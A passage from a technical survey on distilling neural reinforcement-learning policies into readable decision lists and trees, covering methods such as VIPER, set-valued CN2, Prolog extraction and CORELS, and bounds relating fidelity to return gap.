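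Weights of this kind favour performance over faithful description. In a state where every action is about equally good, the weight is close to zero, so the student is barely penalised for choosing a different action from the teacher. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this defeats the purpose of explaining the teacher. In one task from the strategy game StarCraft II, they report that VIPER's rate of successful explanations was about 40%. Their method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the student's action probabilities differ from the teacher's.

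### Letting a state have several correct actions

A list grows longer if it has to reproduce a neural policy's arbitrary choices between equally good actions. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by labelling each state with the set of actions whose probability under the policy is at least 90% of the highest probability. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23, the threshold is 0.36 and the set contains the first two actions.

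The accuracy of the labels depends on how well the teacher's probabilities reflect the quality of each action. Coppens and colleagues trained their teacher with the BDPI algorithm, which gives nearly equal probabilities to actions of similar quality. A network trained in another way may give one of two equally good actions a much higher probability, and the set then contains only that action. They say that the 90% rule could also be applied directly to Q-values, but this fails when returns are negative. If the best action has a Q-value of −10, the threshold is −9 and no action meets it.

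Their list learner extends CN2, one of the early rule-learning programs mentioned in the first section. It builds each clause by a beam search, which keeps the ten best partial conditions at each step and tries to extend them. The score of a clause is

(Ê/E) × (P̂/Ê − P/E),

where E is the number of states in the current training set and Ê is the number the clause covers. P and P̂ count the states in each group whose label set includes the clause's action. Suppose that "right" is acceptable in 60 of 100 states, and that a clause prescribing "right" covers 40 states, 36 of which accept it. The score is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.12. A narrower clause that covers 10 states and is correct in all of them scores only 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04.

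Broad clauses look more accurate when each state has a set of accepted actions instead of a single label. If "up" were also acceptable in 30 of those 36 states and the investigators had picked one label at random for each, about 15 would be labeled "up". The clause would then seem right in only about 21 of its 40 states.

Coppens and colleagues illustrate this on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the top right corner. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering any of a few muddy cells near the centre. In most cells, moving up and moving right are equally good. Standard CN2, with ties broken at random, divided the grid into several sectors. The new version needed only two clauses: move right until the last column, then move up.

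The two-clause list ignores the mud, so an agent that starts directly to the left of it walks straight through. A refinement step, described below, replaced the first clause with six more specific ones and restored the best possible performance. Tracing these clauses through the grid shows that they change the action in only four cells, all in or beside the mud. The refinement added five clauses to handle these four exceptions, and a person could write the same policy with fewer.

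#### Ten clauses for Mario

The larger test used a level of a Mario game in which the player earns points for red coins and loses points for green and blue ones. The network saw a 10-by-10 grid of squares around Mario, each with 24 possible values, encoded as 2,400 yes-or-no inputs. The researchers recorded 50 episodes. To keep the clauses readable, they let the list test only whether a square in the upper right quarter of the grid contained a particular thing, not whether it lacked one. This produced the following list.

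| Clause | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 5), (0, 5) and (0, 1) are empty | jump |
| 2 | (1, 5) is a brick and (1, 0) a red coin | right |
| 3 | (1, 5) is a brick and (2, 4) a red coin | right |
| 4 | (4, 2) and (0, 4) are empty | jump |
| 5 | (4, 5) and (3, 3) are empty | jump |
| 6 | (3, 5) is a brick | jump |
| 7 | (2, 2) is a brick | jump |
| 8 | (0, 2) and (0, 1) are empty | right |
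| 9 | (0, 5) is empty | jump |
| 10 | default | jump |

Clause 9 is redundant because the default is also to jump. The coordinates are also hard to interpret, because the paper places (1, 0) in front of Mario and (0, 4) to his right, which seems to require two different conventions.

A bigger problem is that the list plays badly. Seven of the ten clauses prescribe jumping, which is most often the best action, but Mario has to move right to finish the level. The refinement step is meant to correct this:

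1. The teacher plays an episode.
2. At each step, the algorithm checks which action the list would have chosen, and which clause was responsible.
3. Where the two actions differ, it adds the state and the teacher's action to that clause's own training set.
4. It balances each set with states that the clause classified correctly, then searches for more specific clauses, starting from the original one.

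One of the clauses derived from clause 4 has seven conditions, four of them about what a square does not contain, and prescribes moving right. Over 50 episodes, the refined list, rather than the readable list of ten clauses, earned rewards similar to the network's. The paper does not report how many clauses the refined list has.

The teacher controls every episode during refinement, although Coppens and colleagues describe the refinement as driven by the list's performance in the environment. Unlike DAgger, the procedure never records a state that only the list would reach. It worked in this level, but it doesn't protect against the kind of drift in the car example.

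### Growing clauses into a program that runs

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) turns the list into a program in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules. In a small environment, the method labels every state that any policy could reach. There were 16,944 such states in a task where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. In larger environments, the method uses DAgger.

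The method builds one clause at a time, starting with an action and adding at most three tests. It scores each candidate clause by coverage times precision, giving more weight to states the teacher visits often. Precision is the share of the states the clause applies to where its action matches the label. Coverage presumably counts only the states the clause gets right. If it counted every state the clause applies to, the score would be the share of all states the clause gets right, which an extra test can never raise, so the search would never add one.

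Suppose the clause "if the agent is next to the door, open it" applies to 20% of visits and is right in half of them. Its score is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. With the extra test "and it is carrying the key", the clause might apply to 10% of all visits and be right in 9% of all visits, which raises the score to 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.081. When the search ends, the default clause gives the most common action among the remaining states.

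A test can also contain a variable. "If the path to the key leads in direction D, move in direction D" replaces four clauses, one for each direction, and applies to a grid of any size. One finished program reads, in outline: walk to the goal if a path exists; otherwise pick up the key if standing on it; otherwise walk to the key; otherwise open the door if next to it with the key; otherwise walk to the door if carrying the key. Its last two lines prescribe "up" and "right" unconditionally, so the final line never applies.

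The eight clauses are easy to read partly because a separate search routine in the 133-line program finds the path around walls and locked doors. An expert who approves the clauses is trusting that routine too. Garrido-Merchán also chose the available tests by hand. The method checks that the Prolog program and the original list choose identical actions, so the list that people read is the one that runs.

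For the small environment, Garrido-Merchán adds a stage that edits the finished list. It randomly tries adding, moving or deleting clauses, and keeps an edit only if it raises the list's exact return by a set margin. A language model can also propose the edits. In a test on three lists, Claude proposed four edits. All four raised the return, bringing the lists to the best possible value. The random search had needed 57 to 98 evaluations per list to reach that value.

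This stage corrects the teacher's mistakes as well as the list's. When the teachers were undertrained, the edited lists got more reward than the teachers but agreed with them in only about 71% of the states visited. Such a list would be a good replacement for the network, but an expert who read it would get a poor description of what the network does.

The paper also reports that its lists outperform a "Coppens" baseline. That baseline takes a vote among unordered rules, but the original Coppens method produces an ordered list, so the result does not show whether the paper's method or the original is better.

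### Searching for the best possible list

These methods are all greedy, and an early clause can rule out the best list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that finds the best list for a given set of examples and proves that no other is better. It minimises

(share of examples misclassified) + λ × (number of clauses before the default).

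With λ = 0.01, an extra clause is worth including only if it corrects more than 1% of the examples.

CORELS builds each list from the first clause down and discards an incomplete list when no extension of it can beat the best complete list so far. It can do this because later clauses cannot correct an earlier clause's mistakes. Suppose a list's score is its error rate plus 0.01 per clause, and the best complete list so far scores 0.20. If the first two clauses of another list already misclassify 17% of the examples, that list scores at least 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.19, and a third clause would bring it to at least 0.20. The algorithm can therefore skip every longer list that begins with those two clauses. It also compares different orderings of the same clauses and extends only the most accurate one.

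On data sets with hundreds of candidate conditions and thousands of examples, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best in about ten minutes. CORELS accepts only yes-or-no features, so someone has to first choose the cut-offs for a variable such as speed.

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on prediction tasks, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and suggest that it could be adapted to treatment regimes. They warn that their lists should not guide decisions, because the lists only predict and do not model causes. In distillation, however, the task is only to predict the teacher's action. CORELS would therefore suit the extraction methods described above well, although none of them uses it. The algorithm could also minimise lost advantage instead of errors, because its argument for skipping lists requires only that each mistake adds a cost that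 later clauses cannot remove. Combining CORELS with DAgger would mean a new search in every round. At ten minutes per search, the 80 rounds that VIPER used for Pong would take about 13 hours.

Even an exact search would find the best list only for the recorded states and the chosen conditions. That list might perform poorly in states missing from the data.

### How extraction differs from estimating a treatment regime

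Zhang and colleagues' list estimator for several stages of treatment also fits a list to a flexible teacher, but the methods define mistakes differently and get their states from different sources.

| Method | Cost of a mistake during fitting | States used |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | the predicted outcome it loses | patients in the trial |
| Li and colleagues | the advantage it loses, plus an optional fixed penalty | the teacher's |
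| Bastani and colleagues | the loss from the worst action | the teacher's and the student's |
| Coppens and colleagues | the same for every mistake | the teacher's |
| Garrido-Merchán | the same for every mistake, weighted by visits | all reachable states, or the teacher's and the student's |

Dpic is most similar to the treatment-regime method because both add up the Q-value lost when a simple rule replaces the teacher's choice. The two list learners from reinforcement learning instead count how often the rule's choice matches the teacher's, regardless of how much Q-value each mismatch loses.

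Li and colleagues also had a problem that the statisticians had met. If the same action is best on both sides of every possible split, no split reduces the loss, so the choice between them is arbitrary. In the earlier example of a list that needs two cut-offs, Zhang and colleagues solved this by leaving the remaining patients to the flexible rule. Dpic instead uses an entropy measure, which rewards splits that make one action stand out more clearly, even if the best action stays the same.

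A more important difference is which policy each method assumes will make the later decisions. The treatment-regime method works backwards, so its Q-function assumes that the lists will make them, whereas the advantages in VIPER and Dpic assume that the teacher will. A network might drive fast through a narrow gap because it can steer precisely afterwards, but a short list that copies the speed may crash. Working backwards is impractical when a run has hundreds of steps and one list has to cover them all. Garrido-Merchán's editing stage doesn't rely on the teacher's later decisions, because it evaluates the return of the list itself.

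Reinforcement learning researchers have more and cleaner data than statisticians working from trials. They can generate as many states as they want in a simulator and record exactly which action the network selects in each. A trial provides only one noisy outcome per patient, for the treatment that patient received. Statisticians can use a regression to predict the outcome for any imaginable patient, but the prediction may be wrong if few similar patients took part. They would need a new trial to see which states following the list leads to.

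### How accurately the data determine a cut-off

Exact labels make a cut-off much easier to locate. Suppose a network accelerates below a certain speed and brakes above it, and we record its action in n independent states. The true boundary must lie between the fastest state labelled "accelerate" and the slowest labelled "brake". If the list puts its cut-off at the fastest "accelerate" state, it is wrong only for speeds between that state and the boundary. Let δ be the share of all states in this range. The error exceeds δ only if none of the n recorded states falls in the strip of that size just below the boundary, so

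P(error > δ) = (1 − δ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nδ).

The average error is therefore about 1/n. With 1,000 states, the list disagrees with the network in about 0.1% of states on average, and the disagreement is below 0.3% of states in 95% of samples. In the surgery example from the previous section, a trial with 1,000 patients put the cut-off in the wrong place for about 10% of patients. Halving the list's error takes twice as many states, compared with eight times as many patients for the trial.

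A researcher who can set the simulator to any speed can do even better by testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time. Ten queries narrow the boundary's location to about a thousandth of the original range, and twenty to about a millionth.

These rates assume that the network switches at a single speed. Suppose instead that it brakes when a weighted sum of speed and slope passes a limit, but the clause can test only speed. At a given speed, the network may brake on some slopes and accelerate on others, so speed alone doesn't determine the label, and the share of states labelled "brake" rises gradually with speed. Added disagreement and sampling noise then balance as they did in the surgery trial, so the error is again of order n^(−1/3). With a million states, the error is around 1%. That sample size is feasible in a simulator but not in a trial.

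Even exact labels are also noisy when the list lacks some of the information the network uses. The Mario list could test only a quarter of the squares in the network's view. In VIPER's Pong experiment, the network received images and the tree received seven numbers.

### Which statistical guarantees carry over

If a whole list matches every recorded label, we can limit how often it is likely to disagree with the network. A list that disagrees in a share ε of states has a probability of at most e^(−εn) of matching the network in all of n independent states. In one example, the 2015 search for treatment regimes could choose from 981,000 conditions, which makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ lists with three clauses, a default and two actions. Even with that many candidates, if a list matches the network in 4,800 independent states, we can be at least 95% confident that its fidelity is above 99%, however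 the search found it. Successive steps of one episode are not independent, so the states would have to come from many episodes.

A short list rarely matches every label, but researchers can measure its fidelity to the network on new states. If the list agrees with the network in 90% of 10,000 independent states, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. They can estimate the list's return in the same way by running it in new episodes. Statisticians split their samples for the same purpose when they study treatment regimes, but here generating new data takes only computing time, so researchers can use all the original data to fit the list.

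When the variables are discrete, a state that makes up 0.1% of visits has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being missed in 10,000 independent draws, and this chance falls exponentially as the number of draws grows. If researchers can label every reachable state with the network's action, they don't need to estimate its policy from samples.

The convergence rates that Zhang and colleagues proved for continuous variables do not directly apply here. Part of their bound comes from estimating the Q-function from patients' outcomes, which is unnecessary when a list copies recorded actions. Their proof also assumes independent patients from one population, but in DAgger the states in each round depend on the lists from earlier rounds. Greedy search can still miss the best list, even with unlimited exact data from a simulator.

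## Defining and bounding the lost behaviour

Because fidelity depends on whose states researchers count, there are three ways to measure what an extracted list loses:

- fidelity on the states that the teacher visits;
- fidelity on the states that the student visits when it is in control;
- the return gap.

A hypothetical delivery robot has 100 steps to carry a parcel down a corridor. It earns 100 points if it arrives and nothing otherwise. At step 50 it reaches an open stairwell, and the network that controls it steers it around the edge. Three if-then lists copy the network, each with a different fault.

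| What the list does differently | Fidelity, teacher's states | Fidelity, student's states | Return gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives into the stairwell | 99% | 49% | 100 |
| turns into a charging bay at step 1 and waits there | 99% | 99% | 100 |
| uses another, equally good motor setting for 30 steps | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The first list makes one mistake on the network's route, then spends 50 steps spinning its wheels at the bottom of the stairs, where the network would have switched off the motor. The second list also makes one mistake, but then waits in the bay, as the network would there, so it has 99% fidelity by either count but never delivers a parcel. The third list loses nothing, although it disagrees with the network 30 times as often as the others.

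Bastani and colleagues give a similar example with a row of states. In a version with 300 time steps, the best policy goes left, turns off just before the end and gets a reward of 300. A policy that always goes left differs from it in only one state, but misses the turn and gets no reward. A policy that always goes right differs from the best policy in almost every state, yet it reaches another exit with a reward of more than 299.

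Trained networks produce the same pattern. In experiments by Garrido-Merchán, a nine-clause list for balancing a pole on a cart agreed with its network in about 90% of held-out states, but the list earned a return of about 210, compared with 490 for the network. On DoorKey, a grid task with a key and a locked door, lists agreed with their networks in about 91% of states and earned 0.950, compared with 0.966. Lists with almost the same fidelity therefore lost more than half the return in one task and less than 2% in the other. The loss is larger in pole balancing because small errors add up over hundreds of steps.

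Liu and colleagues found an even wider spread within one task, a StarCraft II battle between two groups of eight marines. A tree extracted with VIPER agreed with the network 76.5% of the time and won fewer than 1% of its games. A different type of student, trained with their own method, agreed 76.9% of the time and won 79%.

Some researchers measure agreement over states that the policies may never visit. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) extracted trees from a network that drives an underpowered car up a hill. They compared actions on an even grid of 10,000 combinations of position and speed, so a combination that the car never reaches counted as much as one it passes through on every run. They also started the network and each tree from 400 states and measured the difference in their returns. Deeper ordinary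 decision trees agreed with the network at more grid points, but the difference in returns grew slightly.

### Where a difference in return comes from

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves an identity that connects the return gap between any two policies to individual decisions. The identity uses discounted rewards, which means that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gᵗ, where the discount factor g is between 0 and 1. With g = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its value. The weights of all the steps add up to 1/(1 − g), which is 100 here. The visitation distribution discounts later visits in the same way, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

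Suppose the student makes the first k decisions and the teacher makes all the rest. With k = 0 this is simply the teacher, and as k grows it becomes the student. Going from k to k + 1 changes one decision, in whatever state the student has reached after k steps. The teacher takes over afterwards in both cases, so the change lowers the return by

gᵏ × average of [V_T(s) − Q_T(s, student's action)],

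where V_T(s) is the teacher's expected return from state s and Q_T is its Q-function. When we add up these changes for every k, the returns of the mixed policies cancel, and only the teacher's return minus the student's is left:

return gap = 1/(1 − g) × average over the student's states of [V_T(s) − Q_T(s, student's action)].

We can also start from the other end, with the teacher making the first k decisions and the student the rest. The same steps then give

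return gap = 1/(1 − g) × average over the teacher's states of [Q_S(s, teacher's action) − V_S(s)],

where V_S and Q_S are the student's values. The bracket is the advantage of the teacher's action, measured against the student's own choice.

Both forms are exact, but they can attribute the loss to different decisions. Suppose a network drives fast onto a narrow bridge and steers precisely across it, which scores 10. A list slows down and then holds the wheel straight, which scores 7. Driving fast and holding the wheel straight would end in a crash and score 0, while slowing down and steering precisely would score 8. With only two decisions and no discounting, we can add the terms.

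| States | Values | Speed | Steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| student's | teacher's | 10 − 8 = 2 | 8 − 7 = 1 | 3 |
| teacher's | student's | 0 − 7 = −7 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 3 |
| teacher's | teacher's | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 12 |

The true gap is 3. In the first row, slowing down loses more points than the list's other fault, because the network could have crossed safely at full speed. In the second row, slowing down gains the list 7 points, because the list cannot steer well enough to drive fast.

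The third row combines the teacher's states with the teacher's values, and its total is wrong. Kakade and Langford warn of this kind of "measure mismatch", in which advantages that are small on average in the states one policy visits may be large in the states another visits. Dpic, the tree-extraction method of Li and colleagues, sums the teacher's advantages over the teacher's states, so the loss it minimises is close to the return gap only if the tree visits much the same states as the teacher.

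#### What data each form needs

To use the form with the student's states, researchers must run each candidate list and collect the states it reaches, but they can reuse the teacher's Q-function for every list. Some networks are trained to estimate Q-values, but others, including the ones in Garrido-Merchán's experiments, only output a probability for each action. For these, researchers need a simulator that they can restart from any state. They try the list's action, let the network finish the run, and compare the result with a run in which the network chooses every action.

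The requirements are reversed with the teacher's states. A single recording of the network provides states for every list, but the values depend on the list and have to be estimated again whenever it changes. A hospital that has only a log of a network's recommendations could calculate a list's fidelity on the teacher's states. To estimate the return gap, it would also need outcomes and the assumptions statisticians make about treatment regimes, such as no unmeasured confounders.

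Researchers who want only the size of the gap can run both policies and subtract the average returns. The identity also shows which states the difference comes from, and it leads to bounds. *RAPID* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots to handle objects, uses the form with the student's states for continuous actions such as joint movements. Student and teacher almost never choose exactly the same continuous action, so *RAPID* assumes that the teacher's Q-value changes by at most L for each unit of change in the action, which means a small deviation can lower that value only slightly. To compare the student with the best possible policy, *RAPID* then adds the teacher's own shortfall.

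### The worst-case bound

Fidelity alone can limit the return gap, but only loosely. In states where student and teacher agree, the teacher's action is also the student's, so its advantage is zero and the state drops out of the identity. Suppose every reward lies between −R and R. Every expected return then lies between −R/(1 − g) and R/(1 − g), so no advantage can exceed 2R/(1 − g). If the two policies disagree in a share e of the teacher's visits,

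return gap ≤ 1/(1 − g) × e × 2R/(1 − g) = 2Re/(1 − g)².

The same argument holds if e is the share of the student's visits. One factor of 1/(1 − g) appears because disagreements can happen throughout a run, and the other because a single disagreement can affect everything that follows. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) proves a version for policies that choose actions at random, in which the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities replaces e.

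In the main experiment described below, R is 0.99, g is 0.99 and one set of lists disagreed with the teacher in 5% of visits. The bound is

2 × 0.99 × 0.05 / 0.01² = 990,

but the actual difference in return was 0.073. With rewards in this range, no two policies could differ by more than 2R/(1 − g) = 198, so the bound excludes nothing. This happens whenever e is greater than 1 − g, which here means a disagreement rate above 1%. To guarantee a gap below 0.1, the list could disagree with the teacher in at most about one visit in 200,000.

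The general bound cannot be tightened much, because in some environments the true gap nearly reaches it. Suppose a hazard appears on a road in one step out of 10,000. The network avoids it, but the list drives into a ditch and stays there. Each step on the road earns R and each step in the ditch earns −R. With g = 0.99, the bound is 2R and the true gap is about 1.96R. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) proves that the dependence on 1/(1 − g)² is unavoidable in the worst case. For runs of a fixed length, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cites a three-state example by Ross and Bagnell which shows that dependence on the square of the length is also unavoidable in the worst case.

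A tighter bound therefore needs information about the task. If the teacher can recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most u in reward, the first form of the identity limits the gap to ue/(1 − g), where e is the share of the student's visits in which it disagrees with the teacher. For a car that drifts slightly within its lane, u might be tiny. For a pole that falls over, u could be all the remaining reward, and the bound would again grow with the square of the horizon. Bastani and colleagues replace the single u with VIPER's state weights. Their bound grows only linearly with the horizon, provided the student is accurate in the critical states. Like the guarantee for DAgger, it does not cover trees or lists.

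### Counting the actual cost of each disagreement

Garrido-Merchán tightens the bound by going back a step in the proof. The worst-case argument gives every disagreement the largest conceivable advantage. His advantage-gap certificate uses the advantage each one really has:

|return gap| ≤ 1/(1 − g) × Σ d(s) × |Q_S(s, teacher's action) − V_S(s)|,

where the sum covers the states in which the policies disagree and d(s) is the share of the teacher's visits that each state receives. A disagreement between two equally good actions adds nothing, however often it occurs.

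The certificate can exceed the size of the gap only because it ignores the signs of the terms. On the narrow bridge, the terms were −7 for speed and 10 for steering, so the gap is 3, but the certificate adds their absolute values and gives 17. When all the terms have the same sign, the certificate equals the size of the gap. A one-sided version adds only the positive terms, where the teacher's action is better, and gives an upper bound on how much return the student can lose.

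The calculation has four steps:

1. List every state that any sequence of actions could reach.
2. Find the student's value in each state. The value equals the immediate reward plus g times the average value of the next state, which gives one equation per state to solve together.
3. Solve a second set of equations for the teacher's visits.
4. In each state where the policies disagree, look one step ahead to find the value of the teacher's action.

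These steps require the exact rewards, the exact probability of every transition, and few enough states to list. Solving the equations by standard methods takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, though faster methods exist when each state leads to only a few others. Nobody can list all the possible images from a car's camera or write down the exact probability that a patient's condition will change. In such cases researchers can only estimate the advantages from sample runs. These estimates tend to make the certificate too large, because taking absolute values stops random errors from cancelling.

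The certificate is also of limited use as a guarantee, because anyone who can compute it can compute the exact gap. Step 2 gives the student's return, and the same equations applied to the teacher give the teacher's. The certificate is mainly useful for showing which disagreements matter. In the bridge example, the gap of 3 might look like one small fault, but the certificate of 17 shows that it comes from two large differences that partly offset each other.

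### The KeyDoor experiment

Garrido-Merchán tested the certificate in KeyDoor, the small key-and-door task from the previous section, which has 16,944 reachable states. The agent and the key start in the left room and the goal is in the right room, and their positions vary between episodes. The agent loses 0.01 points per step and gains 1 at the goal, so every return lies between −1 and 1.

He trained 15 networks, each from a different random seed, until they reached the goal in at least 95% of cases. He stopped another 15 early, after about 299,000 steps, to leave them visibly undertrained. Each network gives every action a probability and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The lists copy the greedy version of each network, which always takes the most probable action. The table shows the average of the middle half of the values across the 15 seeds. Disagreement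 is measured on the states the greedy network visits.

| Training | List | Disagreement | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Size of actual gap | Seeds where the list's action was never worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| converged | as extracted | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 15 |
| undertrained | as extracted | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 5 |
| undertrained | edited | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 14 |

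For the converged networks, the certificate was about 13,700 times smaller than the worst-case bound and matched the actual difference in return, 0.073. The lists earned more than the networks they copied, because the list's action was at least as good in every state where the two disagreed. All 15 lists had six clauses and achieved the best possible return, 0.8122. The one-sided version of the certificate is therefore zero, which is more informative than 0.073 because it shows that the lists lost no return.

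Garrido-Merchán attributes the gain to generalisation. A clause such as "walk towards the key" matches the network's action in most positions and corrects it in the few where the network goes the wrong way. The hand-written tests probably helped too, because a clause that uses the program's path search navigates correctly even where the network did not. A list built from plain coordinates might not have fixed the same mistakes.

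#### Two versions of the same teacher

The undertrained networks show how much the return gap depends on what counts as the teacher. The average differences Garrido-Merchán reports imply the following returns.

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| greedy network, which the list copies | 0.24 |
| list as extracted | 0.61 |
| network choosing at random by its probabilities | 0.71 |
| edited list | 0.81 |

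The extracted lists beat the greedy networks by 0.37 on average but fell 0.10 short of the networks that sampled their actions. KeyDoor is deterministic after the start of an episode, so a greedy policy that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same loop forever, while an occasional random move can break the loop. The greedy networks failed to reach the goal in about 30% of cases. Anyone who reports that a list "outperforms its teacher" should therefore state whether the teacher is the network as people would run it or a greedy version made only to be copied.

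#### Editing the lists

The editing stage always stops, because each accepted edit must raise the exact return by at least a set margin. For example, with a margin of 0.01 and an optimum of 0.8122, a list that starts at 0.50 can accept at most 31 edits. The final list may not be the best one, because the search stops when no single edit raises the return enough, even if two edits together would.

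None of the lists from converged networks needed editing. Among the 15 from undertrained networks, editing improved ten and left five unchanged. No list needed more than two edits. Afterwards, every list reached the goal from every start, 14 had the optimal return, and the other was about 0.001 below it.

Some of the faults were easy to describe. In the three lists that Claude repaired, the clause for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent there without the key never went to fetch it. Adding a clause without this restriction raised the scores of two lists from 0.50 to 0.81. The third list also needed a clause for picking up the key.

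### Return and faithfulness as different targets

Editing improved the lists' play but raised their typical disagreement with the greedy networks from 29.2% to 31.5%. The fidelity of about 71% given in the previous section refers to the states that the networks visited when choosing at random. An edit that corrects one of the network's own errors hides that error from anyone reading the list to audit the network.

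This does not matter if the list will replace the network, because the delivery robot's owner has no reason to care which motor setting the old controller selected.

If the network stays in control, the third row of the bridge table suits better than the natural choice, fidelity on the teacher's states, which counts trivial and disastrous disagreements equally. That row gave the wrong return gap, but it measures how much the network would lose in its own states if it did what the list describes. The loss for steering was 10, because someone who trusted the list would expect the network to hold the wheel straight at full speed and crash.

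Researchers often select lists and trees by return even when they want an explanation. For example, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) used a decision tree in its user study partly because the tree outperformed the network it came from. A tree that earns a higher return than the network must act differently from it in some states that affect the return.

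Combining the two targets, reward and agreement with the network, in one score hides which of them a list has met. Liu and colleagues scale a student's results on both to the same range and average them. A list that earns the maximum reward but agrees with the network in only 60% of states scores 0.8. A perfect copy of a network that earns 60% of the maximum reward also scores 0.8, although only the copy describes its network correctly.

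## How many clauses a given fidelity takes

A list of about a dozen clauses can perform almost as well as a neural network, but matching the same network's decisions closely may take around a hundred. The number depends on what the clauses can test and on the shape of the boundaries between the network's actions. A poor search can also make the list much longer than necessary.

### Every tree is also a list

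Rivest proved that lists with at most k yes-or-no tests per clause can express everything a decision tree of depth k can, and more. To rewrite a tree as a list, we turn the path to each leaf into a clause and make the last leaf the default. A tree with L leaves therefore becomes a list with at most L clauses.

The clauses can be shorter than the tree's paths. We start with the leaf nearest the top of the tree, write its path as the first clause and delete the leaf. Any remaining state that reaches the test just above that leaf must take the other branch, so we can delete that test too, and everything below it moves up a level. Then we repeat this on the smaller tree. A tree with L leaves always has a leaf within log₂ L steps of the top, so no clause needs more than log₂ L tests. For example, we can write any tree with up to 15 leaves as a list with at most three tests per clause.

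The list may still take longer to read, because leaves in a tree can share tests. A balanced tree with 64 leaves has 63 tests, while the equivalent list has 64 clauses with 192 tests in total.

A list can be far shorter than any equivalent tree. Take a list of ten clauses that each join two tests, "if x₁ and x₂, brake; otherwise, if x₃ and x₄, brake" and so on, with "accelerate" as the default. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways for exactly one test in each pair to fail. A tree has to check the failing test in every pair before it can safely choose "accelerate", so no two of these cases can share a leaf. The tree therefore needs at least 1,024 leaves, while the list needs 11 clauses, counting the default.

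Rivest also claimed that, with the same limit on tests, these lists can express every function that either of two standard forms of logical formula can (an "or" of "and"s, or an "and" of "or"s), plus some that neither can. In *Research Note on Decision Lists*, Kohavi and Benson (1993) found a false step in the proof and restored the result by proving a stronger theorem.

### What a grid of cut-offs can express

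For continuous variables such as speed, each test compares a variable with a cut-off. Garrido-Merchán analyses lists whose cut-offs come from a grid. For each variable, B − 1 cut-offs split the teacher's visits into B bins with the same number of visits in each. With d variables, the grid has B^d cells.

A list must give every state in a cell the same action, because those states pass and fail the same tests. If a clause can contain up to 2d tests, a lower and an upper limit for each of the d variables, a list can assign any action to any cell. The most faithful list gives each cell the action that the network takes most often there, so it differs from the network only in cells where the network takes more than one action.

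Suppose a network brakes when speed plus slope exceeds 1 and otherwise accelerates. Both variables run from 0 to 1, and the states are spread evenly over the square. With ten bins per variable there are 100 cells, and the boundary runs diagonally through ten of them, cutting each in half. Whichever action the list assigns to each of those ten cells, that action is wrong in half the cell, so the list differs from the network in 10 × 0.5% = 5% of states. With 20 bins per variable, the boundary crosses 20 of the 400 cells and the difference falls to 2.5%.

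A list that achieves the 5% has nine clauses such as "if speed is above 0.3 and slope is above 0.7, brake", followed by the default, "accelerate". The two cut-offs in each clause add up to 1, so the clauses form a staircase along the diagonal. The staircase has nine cut-offs on each variable, and a clause with two tests contains only two of these 18, so no shorter list of such clauses can produce it. Counting the default, the list has 10 clauses. Halving the disagreement doubles that number, with 20 clauses needed for 2.5% and 100 for 0.5%.

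Garrido-Merchán proves that the best list on the grid satisfies

disagreement ≤ C × ρ × P / B.

P is the size of the boundary (its length for two variables, its area for three), ρ is the highest density of the teacher's visits, and C depends on the number of variables and how evenly the visits are spread. The formula holds because the cells on the boundary form a strip whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/B. When states are spread evenly and a flat boundary slants across two or more variables, the disagreement cannot shrink faster than 1/B. If the boundary follows an axis, one well-placed cut-off reproduces it exactly.

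The number of cells the boundary crosses grows quickly with the number of variables. With d variables and B bins per variable, it is on the order of B^(d−1). For example, if the boundary is where three variables add up to 1.5, it crosses 150 of 1,000 cells with ten bins per variable and 600 of 8,000 with twenty. With eight variables, halving the disagreement takes twice as many bins per variable, which multiplies the number of crossed cells by 2⁷ = 128. In numerical checks with two, three and four variables, the number of crossed cells grew as B to the power of 1.00, 2.01 and 2.91.

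The paper's proof only counts cells, although its abstract presents B^(d−1) as a minimum number of rules. One clause can cover many cells. In the speed and slope example, the numbers of clauses and crossed cells happen to be almost the same, but with more variables, the proof does not establish how many clauses a list needs.

Because fidelity limits the return gap, any loss of return by the best list must also shrink to zero as B grows. This guarantee is weak in practice, because the example with speed and slope would need 100,000 bins per variable to reach the one disagreement in 200,000 visits that the KeyDoor guarantee required. The theorem also applies only to the best possible list, which a greedy search may not find.

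### Three control tasks

Garrido-Merchán tested the method on three simulated tasks. CartPole is the pole-balancing task from the previous section, with four variables, two actions and a point per step up to 500. In Acrobot, the policy receives six variables and swings a two-link pendulum until the tip is high enough, losing a point per step. In LunarLander, the policy receives eight variables and fires engines to land a spacecraft. He trained 15 networks for each of the first two tasks and five for the third, then extracted lists with 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 bins per variable. The search was greedy and allowed at most three tests per clause.

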